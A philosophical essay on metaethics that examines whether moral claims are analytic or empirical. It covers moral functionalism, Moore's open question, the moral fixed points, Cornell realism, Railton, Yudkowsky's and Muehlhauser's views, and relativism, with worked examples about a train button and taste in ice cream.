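The definition requires only that some pair of properties fit the clauses and make the act right, so burning the chair counts as right. Under a matching definition of "wrong", the same act also counts as wrong, although under the second clause no act can be both. If we change the definitions to apply only when exactly one pair fits, then no act is right or wrong.

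We could add more clauses, such as "Mocking lonely people is wrong", which would rule out the idea that wrongness is damage to goods. But some people may reject any clause we add, and an actual property may fail to fit it. When nothing fits perfectly, Jackson and Pettit recommend relaxing the clauses. They point out that when physicists split the atom, people stopped insisting that atoms were unsplittable rather than concluding that there were no atoms. This seems sensible, but it makes it more likely that several sequences of properties will fit well enough.

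Jackson and Pettit accept that there may be no single mature folk morality, only several consistent theories that agree about a good deal. People who used different theories would then mean slightly different things by "right", and some of their disagreements would be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit consider this a drawback, but say it applies to every theory of moral language, because whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question. They also suggest that people who write books on ethics must expect some agreement, since they try to convince others. This is rather weak evidence, because people have been writing such books for a long time and still disagree.

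Hatzimoysis (2002) raises a problem in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* about what to include in the definition. If it includes only what every moral system has in common, it may contain little but trivial claims such as "the just person does the morally right thing". If it includes substantive views about justice, people who hold other views seem to be misusing the word. Hatzimoysis considers the claim that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies. He thinks this claim is meaningful, whatever else may be wrong with it, and objects that moral functionalism makes it meaningless.

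This argument seems too quick, because we can understand somebody who thinks that 54,173,879 is prime even though that could not be true. Hatzimoysis raises a stronger objection when he asks what makes a morality mature. If maturity comes from "open and fair" debate or "critical" reflection, and these are evaluative notions, the definition reintroduces evaluation. If they are not evaluative, it is unclear why agreement reached this way should reveal what is right rather than just what people have come to agree on.

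Even a perfect definition would not show that anything is right. An error theorist could accept it and hold that nothing has the required kind of property. Jackson and Pettit reply that moral language is too useful for this to be likely. People who live in communities have to balance competing interests, and moral words help them do so. It would be odd if these words marked no real difference among acts, just as it would be odd if the platform numbers at Penn Station helped people catch their trains without picking out any platforms. But false beliefs can also make words useful, as they may have done when oaths sworn by Zeus kept many people honest.

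### Moore's open question

Anyone who offers a nonmoral definition of "good" or "right" has to answer G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be the same as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But people who understand the words can and do wonder whether pleasant things are good, while they cannot wonder whether pleasant things are pleasant. So "good" does not mean "pleasant". Moore thought that a similar question would remain open for any other natural property, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

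Synthetic naturalists resist the conclusion without defining goodness. They compare it to water, which is H2O although "water" does not mean "H2O". This comparison doesn't help people who think that moral truths hold by definition, because they need the definition to be correct. They have to show that a question can be open even though its answer follows from the meanings of the words.

According to the paradox of analysis, a correct analysis ought to be trivial. C. H. Langford put the paradox to Moore in 1942. Moore thought that some analyses were both correct and informative, but he admitted that he could not clearly explain how. If any are, then someone can understand an expression and still wonder whether a correct analysis of it is correct. For example, mathematicians spoke of continuous functions for generations before anyone formulated the definition that students now learn. One of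 them could have understood "continuous" and still doubted that definition on first hearing it.

Jackson compares moral functionalism to a long addition. Hatzimoysis gives an example:

145 = 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17

We can understand every numeral in an arithmetical claim and still reasonably doubt the claim until we have checked it. Jackson says we can likewise reasonably doubt the result of the complicated story that leads from descriptions of an act to the verdict that it is right.

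Hatzimoysis thinks the comparison fails. Everyone agrees that both sides of the equation refer to numbers, whereas philosophers disagree about whether rightness is the same kind of thing as a natural property, and even about whether the word "right" refers to anything. This does not rescue Moore's argument, because the addition still shows that a question can be open when its answer is settled, even if numbers are unlike moral properties. But Hatzimoysis is correct that the addition gives us no reason to believe any particular definition of "right". Anyone who doubts the sum can also check it quickly, which is not true of such a definition.

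The LessWrong writers Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) also answer Moore by appealing to complexity. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser agrees with Yudkowsky that our intuitive notion of "good" is an enormous function whose structure we cannot yet see. On this view, any simple definition, such as "maximize pleasure", leaves something out, so whether the things it picks out are really good feels like an open question.

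Yudkowsky expects Moore's question to feel open even for the right definition, as it does for all the simple, wrong ones. If so, the errors in the simple definitions are not the whole explanation of why it feels open, and the question is a poorer test of a definition than it would otherwise be. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he says that even if he could write out the complete truth condition of our feeling of rightness, we would still ask whether what it scored highly was really right, "since you can't read your own source code". An exact description of how the visual cortex encodes blue would not look blue to a reader. Similarly, a written definition would not be in the form in which the brain represents rightness, so we would not recognise it.

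Yudkowsky's reply to Moore can be used to defend incorrect definitions as well as the correct one. If the question will feel open whatever the definition, that feeling cannot help us tell the right function from one that is slightly wrong. We would have to compare the function's outputs with our own judgments in many cases, which is roughly what Jackson and Pettit say moral philosophers already do. We would also need a way to decide, when the two differed, whether the function or our judgment was wrong.

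Muehlhauser has another answer for people who are content to stipulate what they mean. If a speaker says that by "good" she will mean whatever increases the well-being of conscious creatures, it is out of place to ask her whether increasing their well-being is good. This is true, but we can still ask Moore's question about whether what she calls good is good in the usual sense. Muehlhauser recognises this, and offers the appeal to complexity for people who want to know what they meant by the word all along.

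Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie but not about Moore. Yudkowsky had concluded that the ranking of life above paperclips is "logic all the way down". Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thought this simply assumed that life is better than paperclips. Logic needs axioms, and he thought that in ethics they come from biology, particularly that of conscious social animals. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky would agree that facts about human beings explain why we care about this function and not about paperclips. Pigliucci did not see how Yudkowsky could agree, given his claim about logic.

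The two claims are compatible. Even if evolution explains why human beings came to use "better" for a function that ranks life above paperclips, the ranking itself is not a biological fact, just as the history of arithmetic does not make 17 odd. But Pigliucci has identified a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, which does not show that "better" refers to this function. Someone who doubts that it does will not be persuaded by hearing how the function ranks things.

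### Slaughter for fun

Moore's followers have usually thought that basic moral truths are synthetic. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau share Moore's view that moral properties are not natural, but in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014) they argued that some substantive moral claims, which they call the moral fixed points, are conceptual truths. Examples are that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, that it is wrong to break a promise someone is relying on merely because keeping it is inconvenient, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and requires very little sacrifice. "Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that something counts morally against the act, though other considerations might outweigh it.

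Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that a set of norms without the fixed points would not be a moral system. A code of conduct might tell its followers when to bow, what to wear and whom to obey, but contain no norm against killing passers-by for amusement. People might follow it devoutly and feel guilty when they broke it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would say that it is a normative system but not a morality. The commenter of 2011 made a very similar point about an alien that maximises something else.

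Cuneo and Shafer-Landau distinguish conceptual truths from analytic ones. Only sentences can be analytic, whereas conceptual truths are propositions, which a sentence in English and its translation into Croatian can both express. They hold that a conceptual truth is true because of the essences of the concepts that make it up. They take concepts to be objective ways of thinking about things, not mental images. It may be part of the essence of the concept *wrong* that it applies to slaughter for fun, even if "wrong", like "red", cannot be defined.

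Moore's argument does not threaten them as it threatens Jackson, because they offer no definition of "wrong", but it does not clearly help them either. "He killed her for fun, but did he do anything wrong?" hardly sounds like an open question, but questions can seem closed for more than one reason. "The earth is flat, but is it?" sounds confused because of its form, whereas "Is the earth flat?" sounds absurd only because the answer is so well known. Asking whether killing for fun is wrong may be like asking whether the earth is flat, except that we also suspect the character of the person who asks.

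Cuneo and Shafer-Landau restrict the fixed points to beings like us in worlds sufficiently similar to ours. Suppose some creatures could not feel pain and came back to life, refreshed, an hour after anyone killed them. Recreational slaughter might then be harmless. Because of the restriction, such creatures are not a counterexample, and the fixed points can be necessary truths about beings who are vulnerable in the ways that we are. However, the restriction leaves it somewhat vague how similar the beings and their world must be.

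If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who denies one of them has an imperfect grasp of a moral concept. Daan Evers and Bart Streumer disputed this in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (2016), using the example of error theorists, who deny that anything is wrong, even slaughter for fun. Many error theorists have spent years studying moral concepts and use the word "wrong" as competently as anyone else. Evers and Streumer argue that error theorists are not conceptually deficient.

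An error theorist can explain why the fixed points look like conceptual truths. The concept of a witch arguably includes having magical powers, but this shows only that if there are any witches, they have magical powers. It does not show that anyone is a witch. Similarly, an error theorist can accept that if anything is wrong, slaughter for fun is wrong, and say that our concepts guarantee no more than this conditional.

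Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need the concept *wrong* to guarantee more than the conditional. They could point out that some concepts do seem to ensure that things fall under them. If there is a square table in the room, the concept *rectangular* ensures that something there is rectangular, because being rectangular is part of being square. But being wrong does not seem to be part of being a killing for fun, and an error theorist and a moralist could agree on every detail of what the killer did. So it is hard to see how the concept alone could settle that the killing was wrong, unless wrongness can be explained in other terms. Jackson and Pettit offer such an explanation, but they concede that their definition leaves open whether anything is wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reject explanations of this kind. They still defend moral conceptual truths in *Moral Conceptual Truths* (2023) and, with John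 Bengson, in *The Moral Universe* (2024), but the conditional still seems to me to be the safer claim.

### How much the concepts settle

A defender of a single fixed standard would agree with much of moral functionalism. On this view, rightness is a property that we can in principle describe without moral words, though the description may be too long for anyone to have written it, and competent speakers can make mistakes about what it implies. An act also does not become right because somebody wants to do it. If a pill made one man want to kill, folk morality would not change, and neither would the property that "wrong" refers to.

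The functionalist procedure does not produce a utility function. Folk morality might contain the clause that parents should put their own children first, which gives different parents different aims, and the functionalist can leave that clause as it is. The two views also differ over output clauses, which connect moral belief to action. For Jackson and Pettit, this connection is part of what gives moral words their meaning, whereas the commenter's account of the moral standard covers only how it scores states of the universe. Aliens who scored every murder correctly but never showed any tendency to avoid murder would be making moral judgements on the commenter's view, but this is doubtful on a functionalist view, because nothing in their lives would correspond to the output clauses.

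The fixed points settle far less than either a complete standard or a mature folk morality would. The carter from the first section whips his horse to deliver a load on time, not for fun. Even if there is a fixed point against causing pain merely for convenience, it implies only that there is some reason against the whipping. The standard in the table gave 8 to a rested horse with a late load and 0 to the whipping. Another standard might give them 2 and 5, because it treats the whipping as bad but a late delivery as worse. Both count the horse's pain against the whipping, so both could respect the fixed points, yet they differ on what the carter should do if the load will certainly be late unless he whips the horse. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can call both of them moral systems, one of which may be mistaken. Someone who says that "moral" names precisely one function has to find something else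 in the meaning of the word that determines which function it names.

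## What is analytic and what is empirical in a moral claim

Synthetic naturalists do not expect the meaning of "moral" to determine which acts are moral. Hill (2014), in *Synthetic Reductionism in Moral Philosophy*, sets out a slightly broader view in two parts: moral properties are identical to properties that we can express without moral terms, but no moral term means the same as any nonmoral term. (It is broader because the properties need not be natural. Robert Adams, for example, identifies intrinsic value with similarity to God.)

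Philosophers call Boyd, Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon the Cornell realists because Boyd and Sturgeon taught at Cornell and Brink studied there. Bloomfield (2003) writes in *The Rules of "Goodness"* that they used the familiar story about the word "water" to explain how "good" came to refer to something. Perhaps people who say "good" have been referring to a natural property all along without knowing what it is.

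According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, Brink answers Moore by rejecting what he calls the semantic test for properties, the assumption that two terms can pick out the same property only if they mean the same thing. "Good" could therefore have a definition that is true, but not because of what the word means. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* describes such a definition as synthetically true.

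Something other than a definition in speakers' heads must then connect the word to the property. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, suggested that a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. People who drink, boil and swim in water have many chances to correct their false beliefs about it, so their word "water" refers to water even if they think it is an element. Philosophers have found it hard to extend this kind of account to moral words. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) lists genuine moral disagreement among the things Cornell realists have struggled to explain, and adds that Brink has proposed his own version of the account.

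### Looking for evidence

Boyd thinks goodness resembles health. Healthy people tend to sleep well, recover quickly from infections and have strong muscles, and these features occur together partly because each helps sustain the others. Nobody can say exactly which of them a person must have to be healthy, and some people are borderline cases that no medical theory would settle. Yet doctors can discover that a condition everyone thought harmless is unhealthy.

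On Boyd's account, human goods form a similar cluster. They satisfy needs for things like friendship, cooperation, art and control over one's own life, and in moderation they support each other. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education probably help to hold the cluster together. An act is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or strengthens whatever holds them together. Which needs people have and how meeting one helps to meet the others are empirical questions.

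Boyd argues that observation plays the same role in moral reasoning as it does in science. He counts introspection and the use of sympathy to understand other people as observation. He also regards parts of history as experiments. People could not find out how much they needed art until some of them had the leisure to make it, and they could not see what democracy does for the other goods until a few limited democracies existed. On this view, experience could have refuted the claim that democracy is good. If people who governed themselves had regularly become lonelier and more afraid of each other, this would have counted against it.

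The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty about these observations. We can observe that friends recover faster from illness, but to observe that friendship is *good* we also have to assume that goodness consists in meeting human needs. Boyd replies that scientists' observations depend on theories too. He even thinks that moral inquiry had a better start than chemistry, because seventeenth-century chemists were lucky to guess that matter was made of particles, whereas it is no accident that human beings can recognise many of their own needs. This helps him only if goodness has to do with needs, which a doubter would question. Boyd offers his account as an example of how moral realism could be defended, and does not claim to have proved that goodness has to do with needs.

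Sturgeon looks for evidence of moral facts in what they explain. Gilbert Harman, a critic of moral realism, had compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber with a passer-by who sees children burning a cat alive. The best explanation of the physicist's belief that a proton went past includes a proton. The passer-by believes the children are doing wrong, but Harman thought the burning cat and the passer-by's dislike of cruelty were enough to explain this belief. Sturgeon replied that moral facts often explain things. He argued that Hitler's depravity helps to explain why he started a world war, and that strong opposition to slavery arose in Europe and North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because slavery was worse there and then than it had been elsewhere.

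They also disagreed about how to test whether the wrongness of burning the cat explains anything. We might ask whether the passer-by would still have condemned the act if it had not been wrong. Harman needs us to imagine exactly the same burning without its wrongness, in which case the passer-by would have condemned it anyway. Sturgeon thinks we should imagine a different act, because burning a cat for fun *is* wrong. Perhaps the children are burning an old toy cat, and the passer-by doesn't object. Similarly, when we ask what the physicist would have believed if there had been no proton, we assume her physics is still true and imagine a cloud chamber without the trail.

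Sturgeon concludes that Harman's argument will convince only people who already doubt that moral facts exist. By the same reasoning, Sturgeon's own reply will convince only people who already think burning cats is wrong. He would accept this, because he holds that we can test moral claims only together with other moral claims, just as we test a hypothesis in physics by relying on the rest of physics.

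Moral facts may be true by definition even if they explain things. Suppose 17 children divide into teams of five and two are left on the bench. They are left out because 17 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, which is an explanation even though the remainder is a matter of arithmetic. Someone who thinks wrongness is a low score on a fixed function can therefore accept everything Sturgeon says about Hitler and slavery.

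Peter Railton's view is partly a definition and partly an empirical claim. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own condition and no faults in his reasoning, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. The answer is clear liquids, so these are good for Lonnie. They are good for him because of the state of his body and his circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton then defines an act or institution as morally right to the degree that it would be a rational way of serving everyone's interests of this kind, counted equally.

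Railton did not think anyone could prove such a definition. He defended his by pointing to what it helps explain, so we would have reason to revise it if it explained too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition "reforming" if it aims to capture what people ought to mean by a word rather than what they already mean. "Reforming" describes Railton's definition better than "analytic" does.

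Railton's definition leads him to expect certain patterns in history. A society that ignores the interests of some group should be prone to unrest, even if everyone in it believes that it is just. Rules against theft, violence and promise-breaking should become fair relatively early, because almost anyone can suffer from these things and almost anyone can inflict them. Fair rules about slavery or caste should take longer, because one side has so much more power. Railton thinks that history can serve as "something like experimental evidence" about which practices come closer to his criterion. He acknowledges exceptions such as plantation slavery in the New World, which arose late and lasted for centuries. He also admits that the patterns are too general to support his definition over similar ones, such as a definition that takes into account how equally benefits are spread. A sceptic could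 agree that neglected groups rebel and still ask why rightness should depend on their interests.

All these writers rely on an imperfect comparison with science. We let chemists tell us what water is, but *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) observes that we do not defer to scientists about what "good" or "just" refers to. When we change our minds about what is just, it is because our moral theory has changed, and a finding in biology or psychology matters only if that theory makes it relevant.

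The discovery that water is H2O also seems to have relied on some a priori knowledge. It was a discovery about water only because speakers already knew that whatever stuff governs their use of "water" is water. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons doubt that we know anything similar about "good", since a whole society might have been calling the wrong things good. They support this with an imagined planet, Moral Twin Earth, which Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* treats as an objection to causal theories of moral reference. Boyd later suggested that a word's reference may depend on how it contributes to its users' successes. Speakers could be wrong about this, so reflection on the concept might never reveal it.

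### Pressing the button

Boyd's claims about democracy and Yudkowsky's claims about a vast computation are both hard to take apart, because nobody knows all the details. A smaller example will do. In *The Meaning of Right*, the string that stops the train has a button attached to it. Suppose that a standard, M, scores the child's life 10, her death 0 and a delay to the passengers −1. Pressing the button is certain to cause the delay and will save the child with probability 0.9. If nobody presses it, the driver may still see her in time, and the probability that she lives is 0.2. The expected values are:

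- Pressing: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8
- Not pressing: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

Now suppose that an engineer finds a fault in the wiring. The button still causes the delay, but it also weakens the brakes, so pressing it would save the child with probability only 0.1. The value of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, which is less than 2, and we should leave the button alone. The standard has not changed. (Pressing is better whenever it saves her with a probability above 0.3, since 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.)

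A different standard could also reverse the original verdict, even if we learned nothing new about the wiring. If the delay scored −8 instead of −1, pressing would have a value of 9 − 8 = 1, again less than 2. So when someone tells us not to press the button, we cannot tell from that alone whether they know something about the brakes or care a lot about punctuality.

Written out as an argument, the original claim is this:

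1. M scores the child's life 10, her death 0 and a delay −1.
2. Pressing the button causes the delay and saves her with probability 0.9, and not pressing it saves her with probability 0.2.
3. Pressing therefore has an expected value of 8 on M, and not pressing has an expected value of 2.
4. "Moral" names M.
5. You should do whatever has the highest expected value on the moral standard.
6. Therefore you should press the button.

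Statements of M's scores are true by definition, because "M" names the function with those scores. Anyone who says that M gives a delay −8 is talking about a different function. The probabilities are empirical, and we would estimate them from brake tests and accident records. Two people who accept M but have read different records may disagree about the button, and a good deal of moral disagreement is probably like this. The expected values follow by arithmetic from the scores and the probabilities. People can get them wrong, for instance by forgetting the delay, but correcting that mistake takes no new evidence.

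English speakers use "moral" to name M. This is a fact about their language and psychology, and we cannot discover it by studying M's scores.

The contested claim is that you should maximise M's expected value. Scores for outcomes do not determine how to choose between risky acts. A very cautious person might compare the worst possible outcome of each act. If she presses the button, the worst outcome is that the child dies and the train is late, which scores −1. If she does not, the worst is that the child dies, which scores 0. So she would not press it, even though she accepts every score and probability. A defender of the claim can make the expected-value rule part of the standard, which makes it true by definition, like the scores. But an agent who does not care about M can still ask why it should follow the standard.

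One of Railton's examples shows how we usually avoid this question. Someone explains that a roof collapsed because the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights, not two-by-sixes. We can remove the "ought" by saying that *if* a roof of that design is to bear that much snow, its rafters must be at least two by eight inches. This works because everyone who discusses roofs assumes that a roof should stay up. Similarly, "you should press the button" sounds stronger than "if you are to do best by M, you must press the button" because it leaves out the "if". The conditional follows from M's scores, the probabilities and some arithmetic, and Clippy, the agent that wants only paperclips, could agree with it.

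Yudkowsky saw part of this structure. He imagines that his planning machine can save the child by jumping, and describes the fact that jumping leads to her survival as "composed of empirical truth and logical truth". It is an empirical truth that the child would survive if the machine jumped, and it follows logically that a search backwards from her survival marks jumping as one way to reach it. The fact is also more than a pattern in what we observe. If the machine could also save her by stamping its left foot, and did that instead, it would still be true that jumping would have saved her, although nobody would see it happen.

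Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction among the things we can learn about what is right. We may learn a fact about the world, such as that the child survived. Or we may already know the whole situation and only then work out that it was right to act as we did, which is more like finishing a calculation. But there is almost nothing to learn from asking why happiness is good, because once we replace "good" with the function it stands for, we are asking why happiness matches a list that includes happiness. He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, instead of why 2 + 2 = 4.

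His remark about empirical and logical truth covers the scores, the probabilities and the sum. That is enough for the machine, because its designers know that its label stands for "leads to the child living". For a human being, we also need the claim about what "moral" or "should" refers to, and that claim is neither a logical truth nor a fact about trains.

The way people came to believe a claim also doesn't determine whether it is analytic or empirical. Yudkowsky points out that we often reason about rightness by induction. We notice that Martha and Fred have a duty to look after their child, and that Jane and Bob have a duty to look after theirs, and we conclude that parents in general have such a duty. That conclusion might be true by definition even though the method looks empirical. Similarly, the claim that 54,173,879 is not prime is an arithmetical truth even if someone believes it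 because she saw the number's factors on a calculator. Boyd's historical experiments therefore do not by themselves show that moral truths are synthetic. They may just be a practical way to discover analytic truths that we could never calculate.

### Two ways of naming a standard

M's scores are true by definition because the example lists them. Defenders of a single moral standard have never listed its scores in full, so they have to identify it in some other way. This leads to a dilemma, because the status of a claim like "cruelty is wrong" depends on how they identify the standard.

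Suppose first that they do produce a list. "This standard scores cruelty low" is then analytic, in the way Quine allowed for sentences that depend on an explicit abbreviation. But "this standard is what people mean by 'moral'" is empirical. To check it, we would have to study what people call wrong, which arguments change their minds and how they react to cases like the pill that makes someone want to kill. We might well find that the list is close but not quite right, perhaps because it scores broken promises higher than most people would.

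Suppose instead that they use a description, as the 2011 commenter did in identifying the moral standard as the one the commenter would endorse if fully rational. If this description only fixes the reference of "moral", it works like the stick in Paris. A speaker who adopts it knows a priori that the moral standard is the one she would endorse if fully rational, but not how that standard scores cruelty. If it scores cruelty low, it does so necessarily, because a function with different scores would be a different function, but she still has to find out that it does. Kripke argued that water is necessarily H2O in the same way. "Cruelty is wrong" is then much more like "water is H2O" than "bachelors are unmarried", and the defender has come close to synthetic naturalism, with a fully rational self that resembles Lonnie-Plus.

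She could avoid this by making the description the *meaning* of "moral". But then, if she had been the kind of person who endorses cruelty after full reflection, cruelty would have been moral. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this result when he denied that the pill could make killing right.

Yudkowsky's own account uses both methods, because it combines a list of goods with the arguments that would sway him, and nobody can list those arguments. Which arguments would sway him seems to be a fact about his psychology, not about the meaning of "right".

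The defender has a good reply to the first half of the dilemma. Every analytic truth depends on contingent facts about what words mean. A foreigner has to learn that "bachelor" means an unmarried man by listening to English speakers, but we do not conclude that knowing bachelors are unmarried takes observation. Similarly, psychologists might need years of research to show that "moral" names a certain function, and "cruelty is wrong" could still be true by definition in the language of the people they studied.

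The reply also applies to the second half if we treat rational reflection as a calculation. Its inputs are a person's present values, her present ways of responding to arguments, and a procedure for presenting arguments to her. What she would end up endorsing is then a mathematical fact about these inputs, like the millionth digit of pi, even if nobody works it out. The only empirical question left is whether "moral" refers to the result of this calculation.

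This shows that a moral claim can be analytic even if it takes empirical research to discover that it is. But the comparison with bachelors fails in an important way, because anyone who can use the word "bachelor" can say what a bachelor is, while nobody can say what the moral function is. Our judgments may be evidence about its scores, but a particular judgment may come from the function, or from fatigue or prejudice, and it is difficult to tell which without already knowing much of what the function contains.

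The calculation has a similar weakness. If Wei Dai is right that people reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order, then there are many possible procedures. Each has a definite result, but we cannot use mathematics to work out which one the word "moral" refers to. When people are unsure whether something is wrong, and not just because they are unsure of the facts, much of their uncertainty will be about which procedure the word refers to. The defender can keep "cruelty is wrong" analytic only by making this difficulty part of a separate claim about what "moral" refers to, and nobody believes that claim is true by definition.

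### Where the axioms come from

Pigliucci objected that morality takes its axioms from human biology, but he was happy to call ethical reasoning a kind of applied logic. He agreed with Aristotle that morality makes sense only for beings of a certain kind, with certain goals and needs. He told a reader that morality, unlike numbers, is "a contingent concept that applies to contingent beings".

Biology matters to the claim about the button because the probability that the child survives depends on what a human body can withstand. A defender of the fixed standard can accept this, as well as an evolutionary explanation of how "moral" came to name the standard. Pigliucci has to make the further claim that biology justifies the scores.

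Some intelligent creatures might lay thousands of eggs, and their young would all starve if the parents did not eat most of them. Pigliucci could say that it is right for these creatures to eat their young, because their nature provides different axioms. Yudkowsky could say that they have no view about what is right and are following another standard. Alternatively, a single standard might score how well creatures' needs are met, and biologists would have to find out what each kind of creature needs. This standard would permit the creatures to eat most of their young and forbid us to do the same. Much of what it permits would depend on biology, but biology would not supply the axiom that it is better to meet needs than to leave them unmet.

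It is hard to see how it could supply that axiom, given Pigliucci's reply to a reader who pointed out that even the smell of a room can change people's moral judgments. Pigliucci answered that it does but ought not to, and that we should not confuse the psychology of moral judgments with their philosophy. This is sensible, but our evolved preference for life over paperclips is also part of our psychology. If a smell cannot make an act right by making us approve of it, we need some further argument to show that natural selection can.

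Biology bears on whether nearly all human brains share the function that Yudkowsky has in mind. This question concerns whether "moral" names a certain standard, not what scores that standard gives.

### Three claims about a late train

Research on what people value yields empirical findings, and no moral claim follows from these alone. Pollsters might ask a thousand people whether they would accept an hour's delay to save a child on the track, and find that 970 say yes. Pollsters in a slave-owning society might have found a large majority in favour of slavery, and neither Boyd nor Yudkowsky thinks that this would have made slavery right. On Boyd's view, the respondents could have been mistaken about human needs and what satisfies them. Yudkowsky would treat their answers as some evidence about the function behind their use of "right", but they might have changed their minds after hearing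 better arguments.

The table compares this invented finding with an analytic claim and a synthetic naturalist's claim on the same subject. In the analytic claim, "the moral standard" means M. The synthetic naturalist's claim follows Boyd.

| Claim | What makes it true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic: the moral standard scores a child's life above a delay | The scores that define M | Only a misreading of M's scores. If people turned out to mean something else by "moral", M would have the wrong name but the same scores |
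| Synthetic naturalist: saving the child is good, because goodness is the cluster of things that meet human needs and support each other | The nature of the property that governs our use of "good", and the effects of saving her | Evidence that these things do not support each other, that a different property governs our use of "good", or that saving her would damage the cluster |
| Survey: 97 per cent of respondents would accept the delay to save the child | The respondents' attitudes | A counting error, or signs that the respondents were not answering sincerely |

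## The view that each speaker or group has its own standard

Driving on the left is illegal in Paris but legal in London. No traffic law applies to everybody, but a driver can still be mistaken about French law. Relativists think that moral claims are likewise true or false relative to a standard, and that no standard is the moral one for everybody.

Relativists allow different speakers to use "moral" for different functions, so they do not have to explain how the word came to name one function out of endlessly many. They can also easily explain why people who agree about all the facts still disagree about abortion. And they do not have to say that everyone is right, since people can misapply their own standard, as a French judge can misread the French code.

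Many ordinary speakers may have no universal standard in mind. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019) surveyed people's views about the nature of morality, and most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. This falls short of supporting relativism, because non-cognitivists and error theorists also deny such truths.

### Ends, codes and stipulations

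Relativists differ about where the standard comes from. In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Stephen Finlay starts from non-moral sentences such as "If you want to play chess, you ought to move your bishop diagonally." On his end-relational theory, every "ought" is relative to some end, even if the speaker does not mention it. Roughly, you ought to do something, relative to an end, if, given that the end comes about, it is what you are most likely to have done.

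Pressing the button from the previous section delays the train and gives the child a 0.9 probability of living, compared with 0.2 if you don't press it. To set aside what we know about your inclinations, we can treat pressing and not pressing as equally likely beforehand. Given that the child lives, the probability that you pressed the button is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. So you ought to press it relative to the end of saving her, but you ought not to relative to the end of getting the train there on time, because pressing always delays it.

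For Finlay, the link between "ought", an end and these probabilities is analytic. The standard is whatever end the speaker has in mind, and which act serves it is an empirical question. Moral claims sound unconditional because we leave out ends that we expect our listeners to share. We may also leave out ends that they do not share, to put pressure on them.

David Copp's standard-based theory, in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), holds that it is wrong to whip a horse only if a justified moral code forbids it. The code that is justified for a society is the one it would be rational for the society to adopt, given its needs and values. A society needs its members to survive, to cooperate and to live in peace with their neighbours. A desert people might therefore have a strict duty to share water that a people with many rivers does not have. But a society cannot justify a code just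 by accepting it, because its members may all accept a code that serves the society's needs badly.

On this theory, only the link between wrongness and a justified code could be analytic. What makes a code justified is a philosophical question, and which code would meet a particular society's needs is largely an empirical one.

In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Luke Muehlhauser lets speakers supply the standard by saying what they mean. In one of the paper's imaginary conversations, the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism is better than the northern European welfare state. He defines "better" as what tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, and Muehlhauser replies that the evidence favours the welfare state. The theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to charity, and defines "ought" as what a just and loving God approves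 of. Muehlhauser replies that there is no such God, so Craig's definition does not connect to reality.

On this view, the only analytic claims are those that follow from a speaker's own definition. This makes moral questions easier to investigate, but people can no longer easily contradict each other. If Harris says that we ought to give half our income away and Craig says that we ought not to, they are answering different questions. The view also doesn't help Alex, another of Muehlhauser's characters, who wants to do what is right but is not sure what she means by "right". Muehlhauser thinks that someone would have to study the mental processes that led her to ask. This is close to Yudkowsky's search for a hidden computation, except that Muehlhauser does not assume that everybody's search would give the same result.

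### Mary and vanilla

The commenter who held that there is "precisely one" moral standard accepted relativism about taste in ice cream. The other party to that exchange had given the example of Mary, who thinks vanilla is nice, and argued that no further fact could show she is wrong, because vanilla is nice *for Mary*, whereas she would be mistaken if she thought the world was flat. The commenter agreed, and explained that "nice" is short for "nice-for-Mary" when Mary uses it. But the commenter thought morality was like the shape of the world, so anyone who misjudges what the moral standard permits is wrong.

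We could treat "nice" as the commenter treats "moral", by using it as the name of a function N that scores ice cream flavours as Mary's palate does today, with 9 for vanilla and 2 for liquorice. There would then be exactly one standard of niceness in the universe, and statements about the scores it gives would be true by definition. John, who prefers liquorice, would be pursuing something other than niceness, and would not be mistaken about what is nice. This would not show that taste in ice cream is objective, because we would only have chosen to use a word as the name of a function.

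So the claim that there is exactly one moral standard is not very informative by itself, because a name for one function always names exactly one function. But the commenter can't decide how English speakers use "moral", and they do seem to use it differently from "nice". We readily say "nice for Mary", but if we say that murder is "moral for him", we usually mean only that he approves of it.

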